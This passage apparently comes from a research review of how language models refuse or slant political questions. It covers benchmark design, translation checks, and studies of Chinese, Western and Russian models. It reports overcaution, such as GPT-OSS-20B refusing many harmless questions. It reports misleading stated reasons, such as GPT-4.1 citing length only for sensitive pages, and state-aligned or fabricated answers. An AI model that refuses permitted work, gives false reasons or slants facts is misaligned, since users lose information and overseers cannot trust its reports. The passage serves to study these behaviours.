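Asking local people to rate the questions helps only a little. Choi and colleagues had two native speakers per country review the material. The two agreed at least 92.7% of the time on whether an item was valid, but only moderately on graded ratings, with a weighted kappa of about 0.5. Each pair also rated only its own country's material, so the same score may not mean the same thing in South Korea and France.

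Researchers could instead apply one selection rule everywhere, such as drawing topics from the government removal requests that Google publishes. But Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, so this record would make China look less restrictive than it is. Researchers could also use minimal pairs, changing only the country named in a prompt. This controls the wording but not how sensitive the prompt is in each country.

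### How the R1 prompt set was selected

The set of about 10,030 prompts from Naseh and colleagues is an example of how careful selection can suit a test to one purpose but rule out others. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had declined about 83% of the existing list of 1,156 prompts, many of which were harmful in themselves. That left only about 200 prompts that R1 could refuse and o3-mini-high would not.

For their own set, the researchers had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions on the 96 topics. They also searched about 85 million Twitter posts and about 85 million Reddit posts for clearly worded English questions about China. They then removed any question flagged by any of the three American models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B) and, of the rest, kept those that R1 censored by refusing or giving a state-aligned answer.

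About 90% of the final set comes from social media, so the wording is more natural than a language model's, and the set reflects what English-speaking Twitter and Reddit users ask about China. International affairs is the most common subject.

### What selecting on refusals does to the results

A set selected in this way cannot measure how often R1 or the three American models ordinarily refuse. It leaves out every question that R1 answered, so R1's rate of censored responses is 100% by construction. The American models should score close to zero because the researchers removed the questions they flagged.

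Selection can create a difference between two models that behave identically. Suppose models A and B each have a 30% chance of refusing any question in a set of 1,000. A researcher keeps the 300 or so questions that A refused and gives them to B:

| | All 1,000 questions | The 300 that A refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first run | 30% | 100% |
| Model A, second run | 30% | About 30% |
| Model B | 30% | About 30% |

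Model A now appears to refuse more than three times as often as B. Real models are more consistent from run to run, so the distortion in the R1 set is probably smaller, but it is in the same direction. The set also excludes questions that R1 answers but another Chinese model refuses, which biases comparisons with those models.

The same problem affects comparisons between languages. Naseh and colleagues translated the prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They had selected the prompts based on R1's English responses, so no language could score higher than English, and any question that R1 censors only in Chinese was left out. The gap between Korean and Farsi is easier to interpret because neither language was used in the selection, though it still depends on translation quality.

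Two other figures come closer to an ordinary censorship rate. About 1,030 of GPT-4o's 1,164 questions ended up in the final set, so R1 must have censored at least 89% of the 1,164. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics and put all 2,880 to R1 unfiltered. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

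These figures describe R1's behaviour on topics that Chinese censors have already targeted, which make up a small part of what people ask about. The results for single topics are also rough, because each topic has only 30 questions. If R1's true censorship rate on a topic were 90%, it would still censor all 30 about 4% of the time.

Writing new questions after choosing the topics avoids most of the selection problem. Researchers can still use the original 10,030 prompts to test whether known censorship persists under other conditions, such as a different access path. They first need to rerun R1 under the original conditions to get a baseline.

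### Multilingual benchmarks

Most multilingual refusal benchmarks concern violence, fraud and other harmful requests rather than politics, but they still show how researchers move questions between languages and whether they check for unnecessary refusals. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely used non-English languages received very little attention. A later review, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, examined 37 benchmarks and found that they often relied on translated English prompts and seldom used locally grounded categories of harm.

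The early test sets show the same pattern. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, which uses translations of existing safety prompts to cover 14 safety issues in ten languages. MultiJail contains harmful English prompts translated into nine languages. XSTest measures unnecessary refusals with English questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. SORRY-Bench has several hundred unsafe requests in more than 40 categories but no matching harmless questions. *OR-Bench* (2024) expanded testing for unnecessary refusals to 80,000 prompts.

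Later test sets cover more languages and more often include harmless questions. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines translated text with text that people originally wrote in each language. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) tests only harmless prompts that look toxic. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. Some recent sets, including *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), still contain only harmful requests.

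| Benchmark | Languages | Source of the non-English text | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | 12, including English | Translated, locally adapted and original text | Yes, borderline cases |
| *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* | 7 | Toxic prompts rewritten automatically | All 8,400 prompts |
| *SomaliBench Eval* | English and Somali | 100 translated prompts | No |
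| Choi and colleagues | 10 country–language pairs | Generated in the local language, with native speakers making the final selection | Everyday requests that contain a local taboo |
| Lee and colleagues | English and Korean | Professional translation and adaptation | Yes, one per harmful request |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Up to 60 | Machine-translated templates, some with local names and terms | Yes, matched to the harmful ones |

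Larger sets of prompts do not necessarily give consistent results across languages. *LLMs Lost in Translation* used 15,000 prompts in each of five European languages and found that a model could be much less safe in one language than another on the same category of harm. In *IndicSafe*, agreement across 12 South Asian languages was only 12.8%.

### Why harmless questions matter

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a benchmark of harmful requests. In the test by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe help with fewer than 1% of harmful requests, but it refused 32% of the harmless questions from one collection and 45% of those from the other. If researchers gave such a model only questions about a sensitive country, they could easily mistake its general caution for a local refusal.

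The harmless questions also have to seem harmless to people who speak the language. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check a sample of their prompts in 11 languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because the softened version still sounded harmful. If that share held across the whole set, a model could refuse 35% of the "harmless" questions and still agree with the experts every time. The researchers acknowledge that their figures may overstate unnecessary refusals.

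A model that rarely refuses harmless questions may still fail to answer them. *TukaBench* (2026) gave models harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and the models often refused close to half of them. The clearest difference between the languages was that off-target or incoherent responses were more common in the African languages than in English.

### When a benchmark carries one country's norms

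A benchmark's labels can reflect the rules of the country it comes from. For *ChineseSafe*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) compiled 205,034 Chinese texts to match China's rules on internet content, and labelled about half of them unsafe. They filed 12,397 political texts under "Illegal Activities", together with pornography and crimes such as bank robbery. One of their examples of a politically sensitive text is a reasoning question about whether corruption among officials must be hard to eradicate, given that it remains common.

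The benchmark tests whether models recognise the texts it classes as unsafe, not whether they refuse to answer. A model that considers the corruption question harmless is marked wrong. GPT-4o identified only 49% of the unsafe texts, compared with 84% for an early DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters. Political texts can explain only part of GPT-4o's low score, because they make up about 12% of the unsafe half. Even if GPT-4o had missed all of them, they would account for less than a quarter of its misses. The DeepSeek model also wrongly flagged 31% of the safe texts, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

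Other Chinese benchmarks follow the regulator's categories more closely. CNSafe, the set used in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), and *CHILLGuard* (2026) both put violations of core socialist values first, as the national standard does. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) argues that translated English benchmarks cannot fully capture China's regulatory requirements. That is a good reason to use a Chinese set to check whether a model can operate legally in China, but these sets count as safe the same refusals that a study of political censorship is trying to measure.

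English benchmarks also have built-in norms. HarmBench, a source for several multilingual sets, has a copyright category, which *SomaliBench Eval* dropped on the grounds that it concerns intellectual property rather than safety. Even the categories that Choi and colleagues use in all ten countries include "political defamation", and what counts as defamation depends heavily on local law. Reporting results separately for political questions at least lets readers see how much of a safety score depends on them.

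### Checking translations

A translation error can make a sensitive question harmless or a harmless one unintelligible. Ning and colleagues examined 500 translated prompts in Bengali and 500 in Malay. When a language model simply translated the prompts, 71% of the Bengali ones and 36% of the Malay ones contained errors. After a second stage in which a model assessed and revised its translations for meaning and local context, the error rates fell to 12% and 3%.

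Translation errors in even 12% of questions can by themselves create a gap in refusal rates between languages. Suppose a model would refuse half of a set of questions in both English and Bengali. If 12% of the Bengali versions have lost the sensitive point and the model answers all of those, its measured refusal rate in Bengali is 44% instead of 50%. Most translation errors are probably less serious than losing the sensitive point.

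Studies vary widely in how thoroughly they check translations. For XSafety, professional translators proofread the machine translations twice, and at least 99% of a 10% sample then passed inspection. Dai and colleagues had one author fluent in both languages spot-check their machine-translated Wikipedia pages. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their prompts at a temperature of zero, which makes the output more repeatable but not more accurate.

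Back-translation lets people check a translation in a language they don't speak. Someone translates the text back into the original language, and the two versions are compared. In a related check described in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), a researcher read English machine translations of 100 samples from each language in a 12-language dataset. Nearly all the questions were on the right topic, but only 61% of the Polish ones had the intended style, compared with 87% of the Italian ones. Some of the style problems may have come from the machine translation, since the researcher read only the English versions.

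Neuwinger and colleagues point out that safety-trained models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the most sensitive questions could be missing from some language versions. They avoided this by replacing the dangerous words with placeholders such as "illicit substance", translating the rest, and then filling in the placeholders in the target language. Researchers studying political refusals should check for a similar problem if they use a Chinese model to translate questions about Chinese politics.

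A translation can be accurate and still change how sensitive a question is, so comparing the meaning of two versions can miss the problem. Chinese speakers commonly call the 1989 crackdown "June Fourth", so a literal translation of "Tiananmen Square massacre" may be clear to readers but omit the term that triggers a keyword filter. The script can matter even when the words stay the same. Noels and colleagues cite a study that found Western models avoided topics banned in China when the question was in Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, but not when it was in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

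References to places and institutions cause a further difficulty. A Korean translation of a question about an American agency is still about the United States, so it can show an effect of language but not of subject country. Lee and colleagues separated the two by preparing four versions of 670 requests: in English and in Korean, each with American and with Korean references. Their score measures harmful content, but the same calculation works for refusal rates:

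effect of the references = ½ × [(English, Korean references − English, American references) + (Korean, Korean references − Korean, American references)]

Suppose a model refuses 20% of English requests with American references and 30% of those with Korean references, while in Korean the rates are 25% and 45%. Changing the references from American to Korean raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points in English and 20 in Korean, or 15 on average. The researcher should report both differences as well as the average, because the effect of the references here depends on the language.

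This calculation assumes that the replacement is equivalent to the original. Lee and colleagues had native Korean speakers choose comparable references and checked the results by back-translation. For example, they replaced Groom Lake, the American military site better known as Area 51, with South Korea's Anheung Test Site. Both are places where the military tests equipment, but Area 51 is famous worldwide and appears in many films and conspiracy theories. A model could respond differently to the two names because its training data contains far more about Area 51.

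## What do Chinese models decline that others answer?

Chinese models decline questions about dissidents, protests and ethnic minorities in China far more often than models from other countries. Their refusal rates vary widely, however. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model refused 60% of the questions and another 10%. Several Chinese models in use in late 2026 rarely refuse political questions.

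### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu wrote their questions in Chinese in June 2023 and then translated them into English. Each begins with "Please tell me about" and names a person, event, organisation, law or policy. The topics come from three sources:

- events that the Chinese government censored on social media, which earlier research had identified
- events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022
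- Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked one by one before it blocked that whole edition in 2015

In 2023, the researchers tested three Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and four American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" variant of Llama 2). In 2025 they added DeepSeek and GPT-4o. They questioned Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

Each model was asked the questions in 100 separate conversations (fewer for Ernie Bot at some settings), in a new random order each time. The random order stops a question from always influencing the same one after it, but because the questions share a conversation, a model that has just refused several questions about protests may be more likely to refuse another.

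Pan and Xu measured refusals, response length and complete inaccuracy. They counted a response as a refusal if it had at most 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This rule agreed with human and AI labels more than 90% of the time, although it can count an admission of ignorance as a refusal. They counted a response as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

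The results for questions in Chinese were as follows. Lengths are in characters and exclude refusals.

| Model | Refusals | Completely inaccurate | Average length, all questions | Average length, 30 less sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 337 | 422 |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 406 | 591 |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 247 | 322 |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 447 | 457 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6% | 516 | 546 |
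| GPT-4 | Under 3% | 6–10% | 386 | 415 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 6–10% | 982 | 1,114 |

BaiChuan's refusal rate was 60.23%, while the highest rate outside China was 2.8%, for the "uncensored" Llama 2. Developers made that variant to refuse less, so its refusals may be due more to poor Chinese or missing knowledge than to caution. The gap between DeepSeek and Ernie Bot is too small to rank them, because with 145 questions the standard error of such a difference is about 3.4 percentage points.

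BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, including the Tiananmen protests. Ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans came next, followed by local protests, religion, and then Taiwan and Hong Kong. BaiChuan refused very few questions about Chinese leaders, government policies or historical events. The other Chinese models followed nearly the same order. This pattern fits earlier research, cited by Pan and Xu, which found that Chinese censors tolerated some criticism of the government on social media but suppressed posts about collective action.

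### Shorter and wrong answers

Pan and Xu excluded refusals and still found that Chinese models gave shorter answers on average. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote about twice as much as any other model. Without GPT-4o, the Chinese models averaged about 360 characters and the non-Chinese models about 390.

Comparing each model with itself gives better evidence. DeepSeek's answers were 31% shorter across all the questions than on the 30 less sensitive ones, and Ernie Bot's and BaiChuan's were 20% to 23% shorter. The three GPT models' answers were only 5% to 12% shorter. ChatGLM is the exception among the Chinese models, as its answers were only 2% shorter.

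Refusals also make the inaccuracy rates harder to compare. BaiChuan's rate of 8% is similar to those of the American models, but it answered only 40% of the questions. If the 8% is a share of all responses, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely wrong. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives about a third.

Pan and Xu found three kinds of inaccurate answer:

- **Refutation** disputes the premise. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China described him as an activist, and added that everyone should obey the law.
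- **Avoidance** leaves out the main point. A model described how the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.
- **Fabrication** invents facts. A model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Refutation and avoidance overlap with state-aligned answers and deflections. As Pan and Xu acknowledge, fabrication is harder to interpret because a model may also invent facts about a person who rarely appears in its training text. Their accuracy measure matched human judgements only 83% of the time, so the smaller differences between models may not be real.

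### Three tests of other explanations

Government rules are one possible reason for the refusals. Chinese developers might also train on different text, serve customers with different preferences or have weaker technology. Pan and Xu tested these alternatives in three ways.

They first compared each model's refusals in Chinese and English. If Chinese-language training text caused the refusals, whether because of culture or past censorship, models should refuse more in Chinese. The models did, but the difference between the languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Chinese training text therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two groups of models, though it could still explain much of it, since a model can carry over what it learned in one language to another.

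The two versions of a question are also not always equally sensitive. One question asks in Chinese about the "three years of difficulty" and in English about the "Great Chinese Famine". Another asks in Chinese about "internet commentators" and in English about the "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post in support of the government. The blunter English wording could raise the English refusal rate and make the effect of language look smaller than it is, though it affects only some questions.

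For the second test, the researchers used their own judgement to choose 30 less sensitive topics, including Mao Zedong, the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and China's law against domestic violence. Official accounts of these topics are easy to find, or the government allows people to discuss them. The researchers then confirmed that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on each one. Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions. A model that refused because of weak technology or a generally cautious design should have refused them at a similar rate to the more sensitive ones.

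A topic with plenty of results on Baidu probably also has plenty of Chinese training text, so a model is likely to know more about Mao than about a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu. Some of the extra refusals on sensitive topics could therefore reflect missing knowledge. The test also can't separate a legal requirement from a company's own caution, because a company could avoid the same subjects to protect its business.

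The third test compares Chinese models released before and after the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before that date and refused 10% of the questions. The Chinese models released afterwards refused 32% to 60%, while non-Chinese models changed little over the same period. These results are consistent with the Measures increasing refusals, but the comparison rests on a single earlier model. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded its developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai).

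ChatGLM also refused more than three times as often as any non-Chinese model before the Measures took effect, so the Measures can't be the whole explanation unless its developer was already preparing for them. China's older censorship rules, which make internet companies responsible for what appears on their platforms, are another possible cause.

Pan and Xu conclude that the alternatives cannot fully account for the gap and that regulation "may be an important factor". They make no causal claim, because the study only observes models as they are. Their view that companies restrict answers on purpose rests on the models' behaviour, the text of the rules and the regulator's own reports. They quote no developer. (They also disclose personal shareholdings, Pan's in Google, Amazon and Nvidia and Xu's in Microsoft, and write that these did not influence the work.)

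The researchers used APIs, so the refusal rates don't include the blocking they saw when they tested Chinese apps by hand. All the questions concern China, so the results don't show how the models answer the same questions about other countries. Liu and colleagues made that kind of comparison by changing the country named in otherwise identical requests.

### Aleph Alpha's benchmark

The German AI company Aleph Alpha published a newer test on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), an article on a Czech website about AI, the company hand-picked 967 questions on subjects sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Its grading system recorded whether each response gave a balanced explanation, repeated the Communist Party's position, evaded the question or refused.

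Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. The remaining responses group together refusals, evasions and state-aligned answers, so these figures don't show how often each model refused, and two models with the same score could behave very differently. Refusals are reported separately only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which declined about two-thirds of the questions.

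Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in the result because it sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and competes with Chinese developers. But it published its method and example responses, so others can check its judgements about what counts as balanced.

The Chinese models' answers to general questions unrelated to China were mostly balanced. One exception was a slanted answer rather than a refusal. When asked about censorship in the United States, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 described it in a fairly balanced way but ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet.

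Aleph Alpha also found the party's position in 17% of responses from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model. About 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples that Nvidia used in the model's later training came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Aleph Alpha links the two facts, but Jarvis AI treats this as an interpretation. The DeepSeek and Qwen examples make up only 0.04% of that training data.

*Model Audit* compares how favourably models describe a country in different languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in one or both languages, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. DeepSeek's rate was about a third of its rate in Aleph Alpha's test. Aleph Alpha selected topics that China treats as sensitive, which probably explains much of the difference.

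### What Vals AI means by "pro-China lean"

The American company Vals AI published a broader comparison two weeks after Aleph Alpha's. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the company asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions about China in five languages. Vals AI earns its money by testing models, so it benefits when buyers worry about differences between them. Ozerov presents the results as a guide for users, companies and governments choosing a model.

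The study scores each model's "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. A response leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or favours government authority. Readers can choose whether refusals count as 0, count as +1 or are excluded.

How a study scores refusals can reverse its result. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions and criticises the government in the other 40%. Its score is −0.4 if refusals count as 0, +0.2 (mildly favourable to China) if they count as +1, and −1 (the most critical score possible) if the study excludes them.

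Vals AI also looked at refusals separately and found that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. This is consistent with the trend that Yang and colleagues found across four generations of Qwen. Official positions can also appear in ordinary assistance. In some tasks, models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

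A model can also give a state-aligned answer instead of information about current events. During a lead-poisoning scandal in July 2025 that affected hundreds of children, *Controlling information in the age of AI* asked DeepSeek what had happened. The model replied that the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health, and that officials were already investigating. Its answers to follow-up questions about who was responsible were equally vague.

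Some Chinese models criticise the government openly. When Vals AI asked "does china violate human rights?", Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and wrote that the United Nations, journalists and several governments had documented the violations extensively. This is only one answer to one question in English, and Ozerov found that Chinese models gave more pro-China answers in Chinese. The difference between languages was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones.

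The setting also changed the answers. Telling a model that an American company was using it generally reduced its pro-China lean. So did running Chinese models inside software for coding agents, which typically reduced refusals too. Forcing models to answer only yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer they were expected to give. A score from one setting is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in others.

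### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also tested Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

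The rates behind the ratio are less dramatic. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, using a larger set of questions. On average, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The score in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the highest that CAISI had recorded for a Chinese model. These scores aren't comparable with the September ones because the questions had changed.

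CAISI's score measures slant, although CAISI calls it a measure of censorship. A model that refused every question would presumably score close to zero and look uncensored, because refusing a question doesn't endorse any talking points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused many questions in Aleph Alpha's test, might therefore look fairly uncensored on this measure.

CAISI's later assessments deal mainly with other subjects. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capabilities and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds security and safeguards but has no political questions. It does report refusals of sensitive biology questions, which the American models declined more often than GLM-5.2 did. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on hacking.

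CAISI has a national interest in these comparisons. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence". When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited them as evidence that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Politics can also affect when results appear. Writing in Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The department that promotes American AI also controls what CAISI publishes about foreign competitors, although none of this makes the measurements wrong.

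### Why Chinese models differ from one another

Some of the variation is probably because Chinese rules let each company decide how to comply. According to CEIAS, for example, each provider must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and the lists are not public. DeepSeek's recent models seem to rely more on refusing, and Qwen more on state-aligned answers.

Companies can also restrict answers at different stages. If one company filters answers in its Chinese app and another trains its model to decline, the first company's downloaded weights will look much more open, even if users in China see little difference between the two.

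Foreign customers may matter too. A developer that wants business abroad has a reason to make its English answers acceptable there, while its main legal risk comes from Chinese users. Kimi K2 Thinking's large gap between Chinese and English fits this explanation, but differences between the Chinese and English training text could also explain it. The studies above don't test any of these explanations by comparing companies directly.

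Two products built on the same Chinese model may behave differently because other developers can change a model after its release. Ozerov found that some versions of Qwen that others had trained further gave fewer answers endorsing Chinese government positions, although the original slant could still reappear.

Some of the apparent variation comes from the tests. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models* reports that five Chinese models gave false or evasive answers 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin. The test came from NewsGuard, an American company that sells reliability ratings, and used only ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. Because the figures combine false and evasive answers, they can't show which models refused more.

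The results for Z.ai's models are especially hard to reconcile. Vals AI used GLM-5.3 Flash as its example of open criticism. But *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) tested a GLM model that the French company Mistral offers to its customers and found propaganda or refusals in 64% of its Chinese responses and 47% of its English ones. The two tests used different questions, and the models may be different versions. Mendès France also counts refusals and propaganda together, so the 47% in English could include almost no refusals.

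## What do American, European and Russian models decline?

Models from outside China also decline political questions, but what they decline depends more on the company and the year. Google's Gemini answered almost no election questions in one early test, but in 2026 it gives voters official election information. Recent models from the French company Mistral refuse very little. In the largest comparison, which covers models from 2024, Russian models refused most often when asked about Russian public figures.

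### Refusals about political figures

Noels and colleagues tested 14 models and found that 3.3% of the 156,486 responses about political figures were refusals. This average can hide much higher rates for a single model in a single language, because the responses come from 66 such combinations. A model that refused every question in one language would add only 1.5 percentage points to the average.

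The two Russian models, YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat, had unusually high refusal rates. Both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. When asked about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied in Russian that many websites covered the topic, and linked to Yandex's search page. This is closer to a deflection than a refusal, but the judge model was instructed to count any response that only pointed to another source as a refusal. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which is hard to explain as caution towards a Russian audience.

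Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often of the Western models. Its refusals were most frequent for questions about people from the United States and other developed countries, so the pattern isn't specifically American. Gemini refused much less with the adjustable filters off, but that test used an experimental release instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the filters may not account for the whole gap.

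Mistral's model came next. It refused more in Arabic than in any other tested language, including French, so there is no sign that it is especially cautious with French audiences. The model generated these refusals itself, and some may only mean that it lacked information about the person. Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese than in other languages.

The results for only some models support Noels and colleagues' conclusion that models mostly tailor their refusals to a domestic audience. DeepSeek, Qwen, GigaChat, YandexGPT and the filtered Gemini refused more often when asked about people from their developer's country, while many of the others showed no clear pattern of this kind. Only the two Russian models clearly refused more often in their main domestic language. Newer models have replaced most of the versions in the study, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large from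 July 2024.

### Why the Russian refusals are hard to explain

GigaChat and YandexGPT sometimes gave the same preset reply to different questions, which suggests an external filter. GigaChat's developers write in *GigaChat Family* (2025) that its API includes a "censorship filter" to reduce inappropriate content. They don't link the filter to political figures, and it may differ from the one in the preview version that Noels and colleagues tested.

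Russia's 2026 framework law came too late to have caused these refusals, but older laws, such as the penalties for "discrediting" the army, could have made the companies cautious. To test that, researchers would need to ask about the war and other restricted subjects as well as request biographies. Two models are also too few to show how Russian models in general behave, and because both date from 2024, they don't show what current ones refuse.

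### Tracking refusals over time

Dai and colleagues' system, AI Watchman, repeatedly tests language models on 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Between July and September 2025, it covered GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's V3, with DeepSeek tested on the pages in both English and Chinese.

The researchers also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate program that flags text for problems such as violence or sexual content. Earlier research suggests that ChatGPT's website hides content that the endpoint flags, although a flag isn't itself a refusal.

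Each model had its own list of phrases for detecting refusals. GPT-5 needed an almost entirely new list because it worded its refusals differently from GPT-4.1.

| System | Refused or flagged, all pages | Refused or flagged, topics sensitive in China | Pages with inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
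| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

The last column counts pages that a system accepted on some dates and refused or flagged on others.

DeepSeek's overall refusal rate is between those of the two GPT models, but its refusals are much more concentrated. The 20 topics sensitive in China have about ten pages each, so a 31% refusal rate on them means roughly 60 refused pages, out of about 80 refusals in the whole set. DeepSeek also refused nearly the same pages in every run. GPT-4.1 was far less consistent. It refused about 120 pages in an average run, but 173 pages were refused in some runs and not in others.

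GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refuse at similar rates, about 1.2% and 1.1%, when refusals with text length as a stated reason are excluded. Those refusals make up 70% of GPT-4.1's total and 5% of GPT-5's, and they account for most of the difference between GPT-4.1's overall rate and GPT-5's much lower one.

Length may not always be the real reason for a refusal. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", calling it very long and sensitive, but it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Dai and colleagues don't assume that any of the reasons the models give are accurate.

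The length problem also makes it harder to interpret which topics GPT-4.1 refused. It refused pages about American political figures most often, especially those related to Joe Biden, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Wikipedia's pages on presidents tend to be long, so the model may have refused many of them because of their length rather than because they cover domestic politics.

GPT-5 gave other reasons more often. It declined to repeat a page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against powerful men, because the allegations could be defamatory. It declined the "Tech bro" page because it couldn't verify recent claims about real people. In other cases it offered a summary or left out part of the text without openly refusing. GPT-5's 1.2% refusal rate excludes these responses, so it understates how often the model failed to do what the researchers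 asked.

The moderation endpoint attributed 81.5% of its flags to violence. It flagged descriptions of police television dramas and an account of the car accident that killed Biden's first wife and daughter. It flagged topics sensitive in China more often than any other category. Since many of those pages describe repression, the flags probably have more to do with violence than with protecting the Chinese government.

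### Changes in what OpenAI's models refused

AI Watchman detected two changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. One was a rise in GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image, from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025. The rates for GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint did not rise. The topic had only about ten pages, so the increase amounts to roughly four more refused pages, and GPT-4.1's results often changed between runs anyway.

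The evidence for a change on abortion is stronger. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on the subject rose from 0% to 20%. The model had begun to refuse two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The stated reason was that they contained potentially dangerous procedural details or medical instructions. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% a week later.

Dai and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to repeat several pages 100 times each. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat it the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page before. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page.

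There is no matching set of 100 runs from before the increase. But if GPT-4.1 had already been refusing "Abortion" 88% of the time, each earlier run would have had only a 12% chance of missing it, so a real change is likely. The cause is unclear. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September that lets people sue distributors of abortion medication, but the timing is the only evidence linking the bill to the change.

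Monitoring can also detect a shift from refusals to state-aligned answers. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's text on Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, but not in Russian. By April, it was replacing the text with a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

The cost of repeated testing limits how much researchers can check. One run of all the pages cost $150 to $210 for GPT-5, compared with about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages.

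### Election questions from 2023 to 2025

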